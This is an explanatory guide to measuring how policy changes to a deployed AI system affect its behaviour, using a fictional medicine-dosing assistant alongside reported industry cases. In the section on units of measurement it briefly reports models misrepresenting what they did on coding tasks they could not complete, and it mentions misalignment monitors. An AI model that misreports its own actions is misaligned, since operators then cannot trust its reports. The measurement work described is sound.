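# How to measure the effect of each policy change on a deployed AI system

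## What counts as a policy change and what it means to measure its effect

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot on a hospital's website or a coding agent inside a software company. The organisation that runs it, called the operator, often changes it by rewriting instructions, tightening a filter, swapping one model for another, or deciding that the system should refuse something it used to answer. A policy change is any deliberate change of this kind to how the system should behave, whether the operator makes it through the prompt, the guardrails, the settings, the routing or the model. Measuring its effect means finding out how far it moved the behaviour the operator wanted to change, and what side effects it had, which are changes it caused that nobody intended.

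Suppose a health-information assistant gives 2,000,000 replies a week, of which 100,000 concern medicines. Of those medicine replies, 2.0% contain personal dosing advice, meaning that the assistant tells a particular user how much to take. The operator adds a line that forbids such advice and hopes to reduce the share to 1.0%. That share is the target metric, the measure that the operator wants the change to move. The assistant also wrongly refuses 3.0% of the medicine questions that its policy permits. A stricter line could easily increase these wrong refusals, so the operator decides in advance that the rate may not rise by more than one percentage point. The wrong-refusal rate is then a cost metric, a measure that the change must not worsen beyond a stated margin. Experimenters often call this a "guardrail metric", but that term is confusing in AI, where a guardrail is a part of the system.

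### The layers of a deployed system

The central layer of a deployed AI system is the model, the trained network that produces the text. OpenAI changed its policy at this layer on October 3, 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

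An operator can quickly change some parts of an AI system outside the model, including the system prompt, default settings and memory. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Memory is whatever the system carries forward from earlier turns or sessions. Anthropic changed all three in Claude Code, its coding agent, in 2026, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the results. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the interface looked frozen. On March 26, it began to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added a system-prompt line that limited the text between tool calls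 to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more.

Guardrails are filters, classifiers or rules outside the model that block, alter or reroute inputs or outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour to all external use of its new model that involves tools (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Routing decides which model or server handles a request. The operator of the invented assistant might send every medicine question to a slower, more careful model. Routing can also change behaviour unintentionally. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites errors at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests.

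In practice, "policy change" has no sharp boundary. Anthropic's engineers intended the memory change to improve efficiency, and it altered behaviour only because a bug made the system discard old reasoning on every later turn instead of once. Users noticed that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive. An operator that measures only the changes it has labelled as rules of behaviour would have released this one without measuring its effect.

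### The effect as a difference

Suppose the new line about dosing goes live on a Monday. Its effect over the following week is the share of medicine replies that contain personal dosing advice, minus the share that would have contained it had the old version answered the same questions. For a body of traffic $T$, with $r$ standing for the rate of the behaviour,

$$\text{effect}(T) = r_{\text{new}}(T) - r_{\text{old}}(T).$$

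If the behaviour would have appeared in 2.0% of replies under the old version and appears in 1.0% under the new one, the effect is a drop of one percentage point, or a halving. Both figures are useful because the same relative cut can affect very different numbers of replies. A 65% cut from 2% removes the behaviour from 1,300 of the assistant's weekly medicine replies, while the same cut from 0.02% removes it from 13.

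In live traffic, each question gets a reply from only one version of the system, so the operator has to estimate what the other version would have done. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this at OpenAI by taking real conversations up to a user's message and generating the next reply with the new model. This keeps the conversation the same while changing the model. The operator can also keep a random group of users on the old version and compare them with users on the new one.

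"The same traffic" means that the users and the requests they arrive with must match. Their later messages can differ, because a user who meets a refusal may rephrase the question or give up, and those reactions are part of the policy change's effect. Regenerating a single reply misses them. Williams and colleagues accept single-reply regeneration as an approximation, and report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early trials.

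Most operators have something easier to hand, namely a dashboard that plots the weekly rate of some behaviour in whatever version is running. It is tempting to read the effect off the step in the line after release. But the step compares the new version on this week's traffic, $T_2$, with the old version on last week's, $T_1$, and it splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{new}}(T_2) - r_{\text{old}}(T_1) = [\,r_{\text{new}}(T_2) - r_{\text{old}}(T_2)\,] + [\,r_{\text{old}}(T_2) - r_{\text{old}}(T_1)\,].$$

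The first bracket is the effect. The second is the movement that would have happened anyway, and nothing on the dashboard separates them.

A shift in the mix of questions can look like an effect of the new line or hide a real one. Suppose that a fifth of the assistant's medicine questions ask how much to take, and that personal dosing advice appears in 8% of replies to those questions and 0.5% of the other medicine replies, for an overall rate of 2.0%. If the new line has no effect, but a news story about a drug recall brings in people with other questions and the share of dosing questions falls to a tenth, the rate on the dashboard drops to 1.25%, three quarters of the way to the target. If instead the line halves both rates, but a bad flu season doubles the share of dosing questions to two fifths, the dashboard shows 1.75%. That is a fall of only a quarter of a point, although the rate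 under the old version would have been 3.5%.

Anthropic's changes show the same problem in practice. The lower reasoning default ran until April 7 and the memory bug until April 10, so both were live for almost two weeks. The length limits then went out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Each change affected a different slice of traffic (a subset such as one product, topic or user group) on a different schedule. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, and staff at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic isolated the effect of the length limits by removing lines from the system prompt and testing with and without them. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20. That drop is the difference defined above, measured on test prompts instead of live traffic.

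When an operator rents its model, the provider may also change the model or its servers without notice. Chishti and colleagues cite earlier work in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They read this as a hint of an unannounced change, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness would explain it about as well.

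### Why the measurement is hard

Language models give different outputs to identical input, and mostly on purpose. The model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system then draws one at random. With scores $z_i$ and a setting called temperature, $T$ (no relation to the traffic above), token $i$ comes up with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

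so a high temperature evens out the odds and a temperature near zero almost always yields the top-scoring token. Even at zero some variation remains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) traces it to the other requests that a server happens to process in the same batch and to differences between the machines that serve successive requests.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much refusals vary between runs by putting 876 harmful prompts to four open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Another model labelled every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero 5–12% still did, though some of those flips came from the labelling model. The four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and larger commercial ones may be steadier. But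 prompts that a model was more likely to comply with were also less stable, and that pattern probably carries over, which matters because most policy changes mainly affect borderline requests.

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* found a similar pattern when it compared chatbots' answers about diabetes medicines with answers given two weeks later. Accuracy ratings matched exactly in 67.4% of cases and safety ratings in 83.3%. The safety figure overstates the chatbots' consistency, because nearly all answers had the top safety rating to begin with. A provider could also have changed something during the two weeks.

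This randomness averages out over many replies. The operator can estimate a rate of 2.0% to within about 0.1 percentage points from a full week of 100,000 medicine replies. A single run of 200 test prompts leaves a margin of error of nearly two points, twice the effect the operator hopes to see.

Changes in traffic do not average out. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates and the seasons among the causes of these changes. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, across roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, though the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI also updated system prompts in those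 months, so the variation cannot all be attributed to traffic. In a comparison that isolates traffic better, they kept the model and test environment the same and changed only which release's conversations they drew on. The estimated rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of up to about 2.5, which is larger than the factor of two that the hypothetical operator is looking for.

Rarity also makes the effect of a policy change hard to measure. Personal dosing advice, at 2.0%, is a common fault by the standards of this field. A behaviour with a prevalence of 0.003% (prevalence is the share of real replies, conversations or users in which the behaviour occurs) would appear in three medicine replies a week. If a policy change halved it, the operator would expect one or two, and a week with three would still be unremarkable. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that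 occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, where the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

### Offline and online, prevalence and hard cases

Operators deal with rare failures mainly by collecting prompts on which the system has failed before, or seems likely to fail, and running the old and new versions on all of them. This is one form of offline evaluation, which is a test on a fixed set of prompts outside live use. Its great advantage is that both versions get identical input. OpenAI evaluated its October 2025 update this way, comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions on the same evaluations. Online measurement uses data from live traffic, with real users and every layer of the system running. Both methods need a grader, either a model or a person, to label the replies, and the grader's errors affect every measured rate.

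A model's score on hard cases is a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both figures for harassment. On prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were safe, so almost 18% were not. On a sample resembling ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns might violate the harassment policy. The two failure rates differ by a factor of about 300. OpenAI warns that the lower figure comes from an experimental method that sometimes has significant biases, but no plausible bias would explain a gap that large, which results from deliberately choosing hard prompts for the first test.

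Hard-case scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation.

Offline tests can measure prevalence as well as performance on hard cases. The 0.056% figure, for example, came from an offline test that regenerated replies to representative conversations. Which layers of the system a test includes matters more than whether it runs offline or online. OpenAI ran both harassment tests on the model alone and expects lower rates in real use, where other safeguards also operate. Testing the model alone is reasonable for a change to the model but useless for a change to a guardrail, because a test that leaves out the guardrail will find no effect whatever the guardrail does.

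### What NIST AI 800-4 found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) is the broadest survey of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. It was produced by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research, and reviewed 87 papers. The team sorted the workshop comments and the papers' findings into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented assistant.

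| Category | Guiding question | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of medicine replies with personal dosing advice |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Wrong refusals; users who rephrase or leave |
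| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Users who talk the assistant out of the new line |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Legal duties on health information |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people take their medicines more safely |

A one-line change to a system prompt can affect all six, and a team that tracks only the first row will miss most of the change's effects.

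Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology as "nascent". Workshop participants asked for standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. One complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether. These findings, drawn from workshop notes and published papers, are evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked in 2025. The team did not test whether any particular method works. OpenAI's work on prevalence, which appeared in July 2026, has since narrowed some of the gap, but it comes from one developer with access to its own logs.

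Participants said it was hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to check that each new feature fits policy before it goes live. The number of human reviewers also grows more slowly than the number of users. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. One asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the detection of drift, the gradual movement of inputs or performance away from where they started. Rao and colleagues record the question without an answer. The question matters because an operator that changes its prompt every week never has an undisturbed stretch of data against which to see drift.

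How often to measure also remains open. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and others wondered whether to measure on a fixed schedule or in response to events. Part of the answer is easy for policy changes, because the operator picks the release date and can measure the old version first, while everyone is still using it.

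## What the monitoring plan should specify before release

An operator should complete a short monitoring plan before it releases a new rule. The plan should state the predicted effect and how the operator will compare the old version with the new one, because some comparisons are no longer possible once everyone has the new version. The plan below is for the dosing rule. The assistant and every entry in the plan are fictional.

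| Field | Entry for the dosing rule |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Add to the system prompt: "Do not tell users what dose of a medicine they personally should take. You may explain the dosing printed on the label." Model, tools and settings stay the same. |
| Traffic affected | The model reads the line before all 2,000,000 weekly replies. The rule concerns the 100,000 about medicines. |
| Reason and expected mechanism | A pharmacist found replies that worked out doses for individual users, and the current prompt has no line on this. A clear ban should lead the model to give label information and refer the user to a pharmacist. |
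| Target metric | Share of medicine replies with personal dosing advice, now 2.0%. It should fall, and the aim is 1.0%. Smallest worthwhile effect: a fall of 0.5 percentage points. |
| Cost metric | Wrong refusals of permitted medicine questions, now 3.0%. Margin: one percentage point above the old version. |
| Slices | Questions that ask how much to take; questions about children; languages other than English; later turns of long conversations; replies on other topics |
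| Comparison | Before release, both versions answer the same past questions. After release, a random 10% of users get the new line, then 50%, then 90%. The last 10% stay on the old version. |
| Sample size and duration | 15,000 graded medicine replies per version, over two full weeks at the 10% stage |
| Grader | Version 3 of the grading model, its instructions and its label definitions, for both versions of the assistant |
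| Forecast | Dosing advice 1.1%, wrong refusals 3.5%, dated before the first live result |
| Who decides | The head of medication safety. The engineer on call may restore the old version at any hour without asking. |
| Conditions for rollback | Wrong refusals more than one point above the old version at a scheduled check, or one confirmed case in which the assistant withheld emergency advice after an overdose |
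| Later measurements | 30 and 90 days after the last stage begins, and after any change of model |

Few teams write down nearly this much. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects. Programmers attach a short message to each change they save, but only 21.9% of the messages for these changes mentioned the prompt. Most of those were no more informative than "Tweak prompts", which leaves about 7% with any detail.

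The record is better for well-known coding agents. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) traced 496 changes to the instructions of four of them, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found a stated reason for 90%. But only 48% came with a reason for the new instructions themselves. The other stated reasons were for a new feature or a code clean-up that changed the prompt along with it. Paixão and colleagues also searched review discussions and linked issues, where reasons are easier to find, so the better record isn't evidence of progress since 2024. Review seems to help. Developers gave no reason for 7% of the changes that went through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can examine before it joins the main code, and for 38% of those that skipped one. Part of that gap may arise because developers skip review when there is little to explain.

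Even well-documented changes usually come without tests. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 101 projects that had explained their prompt changes and found only seven with test cases or example inputs that let them run the old and new prompts. The responses changed as intended in four of the seven, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a rate, but a team that never compares the two versions can't tell when an edit has had no effect.

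### Describing the change

The plan should include the full text that reaches the model before and after the change, together with the model version and settings. Without that record, nobody can rerun the old version or be sure of restoring it. The exact text can be hard to determine because software often assembles it at the moment of use. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 coding-agent releases sent to its model. In the latest release of Claude Code, the system prompt made up 13% of the request and definitions of the tools available to the model made up 77%. The description of one tool was longer than all the instruction text outside the definitions. A developer can also replace every instruction by changing one line of code to point to a different file.

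Reading the whole text also exposes contradictions. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that had introduced a contradiction. In one case, the prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length" and later added "Keep it short!" If the medicine assistant already has a line telling it to give complete, specific answers, that line will conflict with the dosing rule.

The traffic field matters because a change often affects more traffic than it was meant to. Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code because one new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, but the limit also affected two older models. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. The dosing rule also applies to more than medicine replies, and an operator that overlooks this will look for side effects only in medicine replies. It may also calculate the target metric over the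 wrong traffic. If only medicine replies contain dosing advice, the hoped-for improvement across all 2,000,000 replies is a drop from 0.10% to 0.05%, which is easy to miss on a dashboard.

The same field should list whatever else is changing for those users. When Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce their memory bug, two unrelated experiments interfered, one by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several people or organisations may be able to edit the same prompt at any time, and gives the example of xAI, which revised the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function repeatedly within one week.

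The plan should state how the change is expected to work, so that the operator can check whether the target metric improved for the intended reason. If the dosing rule works as planned, dosing advice will fall, referrals to pharmacists will rise, and most of the movement will occur in questions about how much to take. Dosing advice would also fall if the assistant began to refuse more medicine questions, so the operator can't distinguish the two cases from that metric alone.

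Leaving out the reason for a change causes problems later, when someone wants to shorten the prompt. Paixão and colleagues looked at 24 changes that had stated reasons and affected text about permissions and actions that are hard to undo. Thirteen cited the model's behaviour and only two cited safety. The developers may well have had safety in mind, but a successor who finds such a line has little evidence that it protects anyone.

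### Choosing the measures

The plan needs to specify one target metric, so that the operator cannot pick a more flattering one afterwards. It also needs to specify the smallest improvement that would justify keeping the change (the smallest worthwhile effect). With this much traffic, a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% can be statistically significant, and without a minimum someone will report it as a success. For the dosing rule the minimum is half a percentage point, so a fall to 1.4% would justify keeping the rule even though it misses the aim, but a fall to 1.6% would not.

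Setting a margin for each metric that might get worse similarly forces a decision about how much harm to accept. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its tests had found that this slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. After users complained, Anthropic concluded that this was the wrong trade-off. A margin would have made someone decide beforehand how much loss of intelligence was acceptable. It might not have prevented the mistake, since the tests may have understated the loss users would notice.

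Measuring slices separately helps catch harm that an average hides. Suppose that 5% of medicine questions concern children, and that the new line raises the rate of wrong refusals on those questions from 3% to 13%. The rate across all medicine questions would rise by only half a percentage point, well inside the margin.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of a small model, Qwen 2.5. On a task that required strictly formatted data, correct responses rose from 4 out of 30 to 22. On a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents, they fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Someone who pooled the two tasks would have seen 30 passes out of 60 before the change and 31 after it, and concluded that the rules made no difference. Both changes are much too large to be chance, but Commey ran each case once, on template-based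 questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models or real traffic.

The grader field keeps a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in the assistant. If the operator tightens its definition of "personal dosing advice" in the week of release, the measured rate can drop from 2.0% to 1.6% even though the replies stay the same. Freezing the grader means fixing the grading model, its instructions and its label definitions, and using them on replies from both versions. An operator that rents its grading model should also store the replies where privacy rules allow, so that a new grader can label both sets again if the provider retires the model.

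### Planning the comparison and the forecast

Some comparisons are impossible after release unless the operator prepares for them. Before the rollout is complete, the operator has to set aside a holdback group, which is a random set of users who stay on the old version. Replay, in which the changed system regenerates replies to past conversations, requires logs that the operator might otherwise delete. An operator that has arranged neither can only compare its dashboard metrics from before and after the release.

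The smallest worthwhile effect determines the required sample size, and the calculation belongs in the discussion of staged rollouts (releases to a growing share of traffic). The plan should also state a duration, because without an end date the operator will be tempted to stop when the results look good. A tenth of users would produce 15,000 medicine replies in about a week and a half, but that period could include one weekend or two, and people may ask different questions at weekends, so the plan runs for two full weeks.

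A frozen forecast is a prediction of post-release rates that the operator fixes before seeing live results. Without one, almost any outcome can seem expected in hindsight. Suppose the forecast is 1.1% and the live rate is 1.5%. The rule has achieved a worthwhile reduction, but the offline tests overestimated it, so the operator should rely on them less next time.

### Assigning the decision

Mixed results are common, so the plan should name who decides what to do about them. Otherwise the decision tends to fall to the people who wrote the change and want it to stay. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends explicitly assigning who designs, runs and reviews the tests, for example by separating developers from independent testers and subject experts. Zhou also recommends thresholds that lead to stated actions, such as blocking a release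 or opening an incident, because good tests may otherwise not influence what the organisation does.

Rollback means restoring the version that ran before the change. The plan should state the conditions for it, because otherwise people will have to argue about them during an incident, when they are tired and the data is incomplete. The dosing plan has one condition based on a rate and one based on a single event. The single-event condition is there because a withheld emergency instruction would barely change a rate measured over 100,000 replies, so the rate would trigger a rollback too late.

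The monitoring plan should set dates for later measurements, because the first result may not last. The underlying model may change, and users may learn to phrase their questions differently, so a dosing rule that worked in its first two weeks could be useless or far too strict three months later. Without set dates, a team usually moves on to its next change and treats the first result as permanent.

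### Why the operator fixes these choices beforehand

Imagine that the new line has no effect whatever, and that the operator examines 20 metrics after release. At the usual 5% significance threshold, each metric has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.025)^{20}\approx 0.40.$$

If the operator also splits each metric across five slices, it has 100 chances to find an improvement, and the probability of finding at least one rises to 92%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but an operator that chooses its target metric after looking at the results can still report an improvement from a change that had no effect.

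Choosing when to stop an experiment has a similar effect. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman and Pekelis) estimates that about 73% of experimenters comparing two versions of something online stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the experiments stopped this way, the share of positive findings with no real effect behind them rose from 33% to 40%. The 33% is high because about three quarters of the tested changes did nothing. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) estimates a similar share, 28–37%, for one set of website tests.

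*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* covers 2,270 experiments at 242 firms and finds essentially no p-hacking, even though its methods could have detected a modest amount. By contrast, Knowledge at Wharton's *What marketers are doing wrong in data analytics* puts the share of marketers who p-hack at 57%. Software may explain the difference, because the data in the Wharton article came from the Optimizely platform before it added safeguards. Another possibility is that each of the 2,270 experiments had a designated target metric. This is consistent with the case for choosing a target metric in advance but doesn't prove it, because firms also have a financial reason to avoid misleading themselves.

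An AI operator is probably more exposed to false successes than an online shop, because it can choose among dozens of behaviour rates and has no later sales figures to correct a mistake. It should still look at metrics outside the plan and treat a surprising result there as a reason for another test. It can also amend the plan, as long as it dates the amendment and has not yet seen the results.

### Published frameworks for prompt and model updates

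Several published frameworks cover parts of such a plan. Chishti and colleagues designed theirs for operators whose provider may update a model without warning, but it works equally well for an operator's own changes. The operator writes "production contracts", which are behavioural requirements with measurable thresholds, and groups test prompts by type of risk. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any update that misses the threshold in even one group. For a coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests and that there should be no security violations. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and the trial had only 25 prompts. A threshold of zero is especially hard to verify, because 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

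Zhou's framework is closer to the medicine example. It treats advice outside a product's declared purpose as a risk even when the advice is correct, such as a treatment recommendation from an assistant meant only to explain how to configure research software. A frozen test suite runs again whenever the operator changes the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents. The framework is an untested proposal that Zhou assembled from earlier research and experience with one product.

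*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines quality, cost and speed into one score, using weights that are public in the code. Policy compliance counts for 25% of the score when risk is the priority and 15% when speed is. A version that violates policy cannot pass the release gate, whatever its total. If an operator relied on the score alone, faster replies could offset a safety failure. Maiorano tested the gate by removing key safety instructions from a system that routes support tickets. Policy compliance fell by more than 90 percentage points on both sets of tickets, and the gate blocked the release. A rise of one percentage point in wrong refusals would be far harder to catch than such a crude fault.

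Commey recommends that every application have at least a varied test set with explicit pass conditions, recorded versions of prompts and models, and a sample that people have reviewed. About 100 examples are enough to start, but riskier systems need more. These requirements cover the evidence an operator should keep and leave most live measurement to other documents. Regulators have their own change-control plans for medical devices, which belong with the legal duties.

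*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda that draws on a workshop, lists as an unsolved problem how to define a regression (a loss of behaviour that used to work) when outputs vary from run to run. The dosing plan avoids this problem by setting margins on rates. One refusal of a question that the assistant answered last week doesn't prove a regression, but a rise of more than one point in the refusal rate across thousands of questions does.

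### Scaling the plan to the risk

For a change as small as a corrected spelling, the plan can be a short form with six entries: the text before and after, the reason, the traffic affected, the results of a fixed test suite on both versions, the name of the person who approved the edit, and a date for a single check of the live cost metrics. Completing it takes perhaps ten minutes once the test suite exists. A new safety rule needs the full thirteen-field form.

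The choice between the forms should depend on what could go wrong. The length of the edit is a poor guide. The dosing rule is only two sentences, but a mistake in it could leave a parent without an answer about a child's medicine. A sensible operator would use the full form for any edit that changes what the system may do or concerns a topic where a bad answer can injure someone.

Some teams would prefer to exempt small changes altogether, and they have a serious case. Anthropic published 494 stable releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and August 2026, almost one a day. Practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described a never-ending cycle of adding a policy rule to the prompt, running a quick check and waiting for the next problem. They distinguished this from formal tests with hand-labelled examples, which are expensive. Many edits also aren't meant to change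 the meaning. Rewordings, formatting changes and spelling or grammar corrections made up about 30% of the edits that Tafreshipour and colleagues collected. If every edit requires a long form, people will probably bundle several together to save paperwork, and then nobody can separate their effects.

Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which small changes are harmless. Anthropic's length limit was also two sentences long. Several weeks of internal testing showed no visible problem, and only a broader set of tests later revealed the 3% drop. *CASPER* (2026), which presents a method for choosing what to retest after a change, includes a coding agent whose developers reworded the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of software issues it resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. Some of that could be chance, but a different prompt change raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, so prompt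 edits can have large effects in either direction.

An exemption for small changes would also cover almost every change. When Paixão and colleagues compared successive releases of the coding agents, the median change affected between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent.

A better rule is to let small changes skip the full form but still require the short one. Anthropic adopted a similar rule after its difficulties, and now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change could make the model less capable, it adds a waiting period, more tests and a gradual rollout. Someone still has to decide which changes are small, and the author of an edit is the person most likely to think it trivial. An operator can check these decisions by picking one in twenty short-form changes at random and measuring their effects in full. If several have real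 effects, too many changes are getting the short form.

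## Measuring whether the change did what it was meant to do

The monitoring plan names a target metric, but someone still has to define how to measure it. Reporting that 2.0% of medicine replies contain personal dosing advice, for example, requires deciding what counts as such advice, which things to count, and how far to trust the grader. A mistake in any of these decisions can hide a real improvement or show one that didn't happen.

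### Turning a policy sentence into a question for a grader

The new line forbids personal dosing advice but allows label information. A person reading it knows roughly what it means, but a grader needs a yes-or-no question that two people would answer the same way. One candidate is "Does the reply state how much of a medicine to take, or how often, and apply that to a particular person?" The answer is no for "The label says adults can take one or two tablets every four hours" and yes for "At your weight, two tablets is fine."

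Some replies will still be hard to classify. If a parent asks about a six-year-old and the assistant quotes the label's line for six-year-olds, the reply is both label information and the dose for that child. "Skip the dose you missed" has no number in it but tells the user what to take. The policy sentence doesn't cover either case, so the operator has to decide both and add them, with the decisions, to the grader's instructions. To find such cases, the operator can have two pharmacists separately label the same few hundred replies, then rewrite the definition wherever their labels differ. Some of those replies should come from test runs of the new version, which may produce kinds of borderline replies that the old version never gave. The grader also needs the user's message, because "yes, two is fine" is dosing advice only after a question about tablets.

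OpenAI followed a similar process for conversations about mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and OpenAI used them both to train the model and to track its performance.

A strict definition will sometimes annoy the people who apply it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to content its policies forbid. When specialists check items that the grading model flagged wrongly, they find that most are only just permitted and few are harmless. Dobi and colleagues still count these as grading errors, because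 the metric has to follow the written policy. A pharmacist who dislikes a permitted reply has found a reason to change the policy, but should still label the reply as permitted.

When a person and a grading model disagree, the model is sometimes right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a grader with web access and human checkers agreed on 75% of factual claims. When OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more genuine errors than the people had. OpenAI was checking its own grader, but the result supports having an expert settle disagreements instead of assuming the human label is correct. Meta does something similar on Facebook and Instagram, where a third reviewer breaks the tie if two reviewers label a sample differently.

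### Choosing the unit and the denominator

The dosing plan counts replies, so it can show a drop in dosing advice even when users still get it. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take. The old version gives a dose in its first reply. The new version declines at first, then gives the dose when the user asks again. The share of replies with dosing advice falls from 100% to 50%, but the share of conversations with it stays at 100%.

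The rate of a problem can depend heavily on whether it is counted per user or per message. In OpenAI's figures for mental health emergencies, about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only about 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The per-user rates are higher because a user is counted even if only one of their many messages is worrying.

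The measured size of an improvement can also depend on the unit, such as a single claim or a whole response. In the GPT-5 system card, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% smaller for gpt-5-main, GPT-5's fast model, than for its predecessor GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major factual error was 44% smaller. Part of the difference between these figures arises because the per-claim figure includes minor errors.

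Agents carry out tasks by taking many actions, so their behavior needs to be measured over the whole task. OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could not complete, for example because they had no network access, and measured how often each model misrepresented what it had done. The rate was 47% for the older model o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking. To detect this kind of deception, a grader has to compare the model's final message with its actions. Measuring misconduct per action would be misleading, because an agent that made twice as many harmless tool calls would appear to have halved its rate of misconduct.

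For most policy changes to a chatbot, the rate of the targeted behaviour per reply is a sensible target metric, as long as the operator also reports the rate per conversation. If the rate per reply falls but the rate per conversation doesn't, users are getting round the rule.

The denominator is the traffic over which the operator calculates the rate. Meta divides by views of content instead of by posts, since a forbidden post does more harm when more people see it. For the dosing rule, the denominator is replies about medicines, which the operator should identify from the user's question. If a classifier looked for medicine words in the reply instead, the new version could change the denominator just by wording its replies differently. A short answer such as "Please ask your pharmacist about that" might no longer count as a medicine reply, and the rate would change for reasons unrelated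 to dosing advice.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss replies that contain dosing advice, or flag replies that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of replies with dosing advice that it flags, and its specificity is the share of replies without dosing advice that it does not flag. Suppose the grader for the medicine assistant has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. For every 100,000 medicine replies, the results look like this.

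| | Before | After | After, if specificity drops to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with dosing advice | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| Other replies flagged by mistake | 980 | 990 | 1,980 |
| Observed rate | 2.78% | 1.89% | 2.88% |

The rule halved dosing advice, but the observed rate fell by only 32% because of the grader's false flags. Missed cases don't distort the relative change, because they lower the rates before and after the rule in the same proportion. With 90% sensitivity and no false flags, the observed rate would correctly halve, from 1.8% to 0.9%.

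Reversing the arithmetic recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

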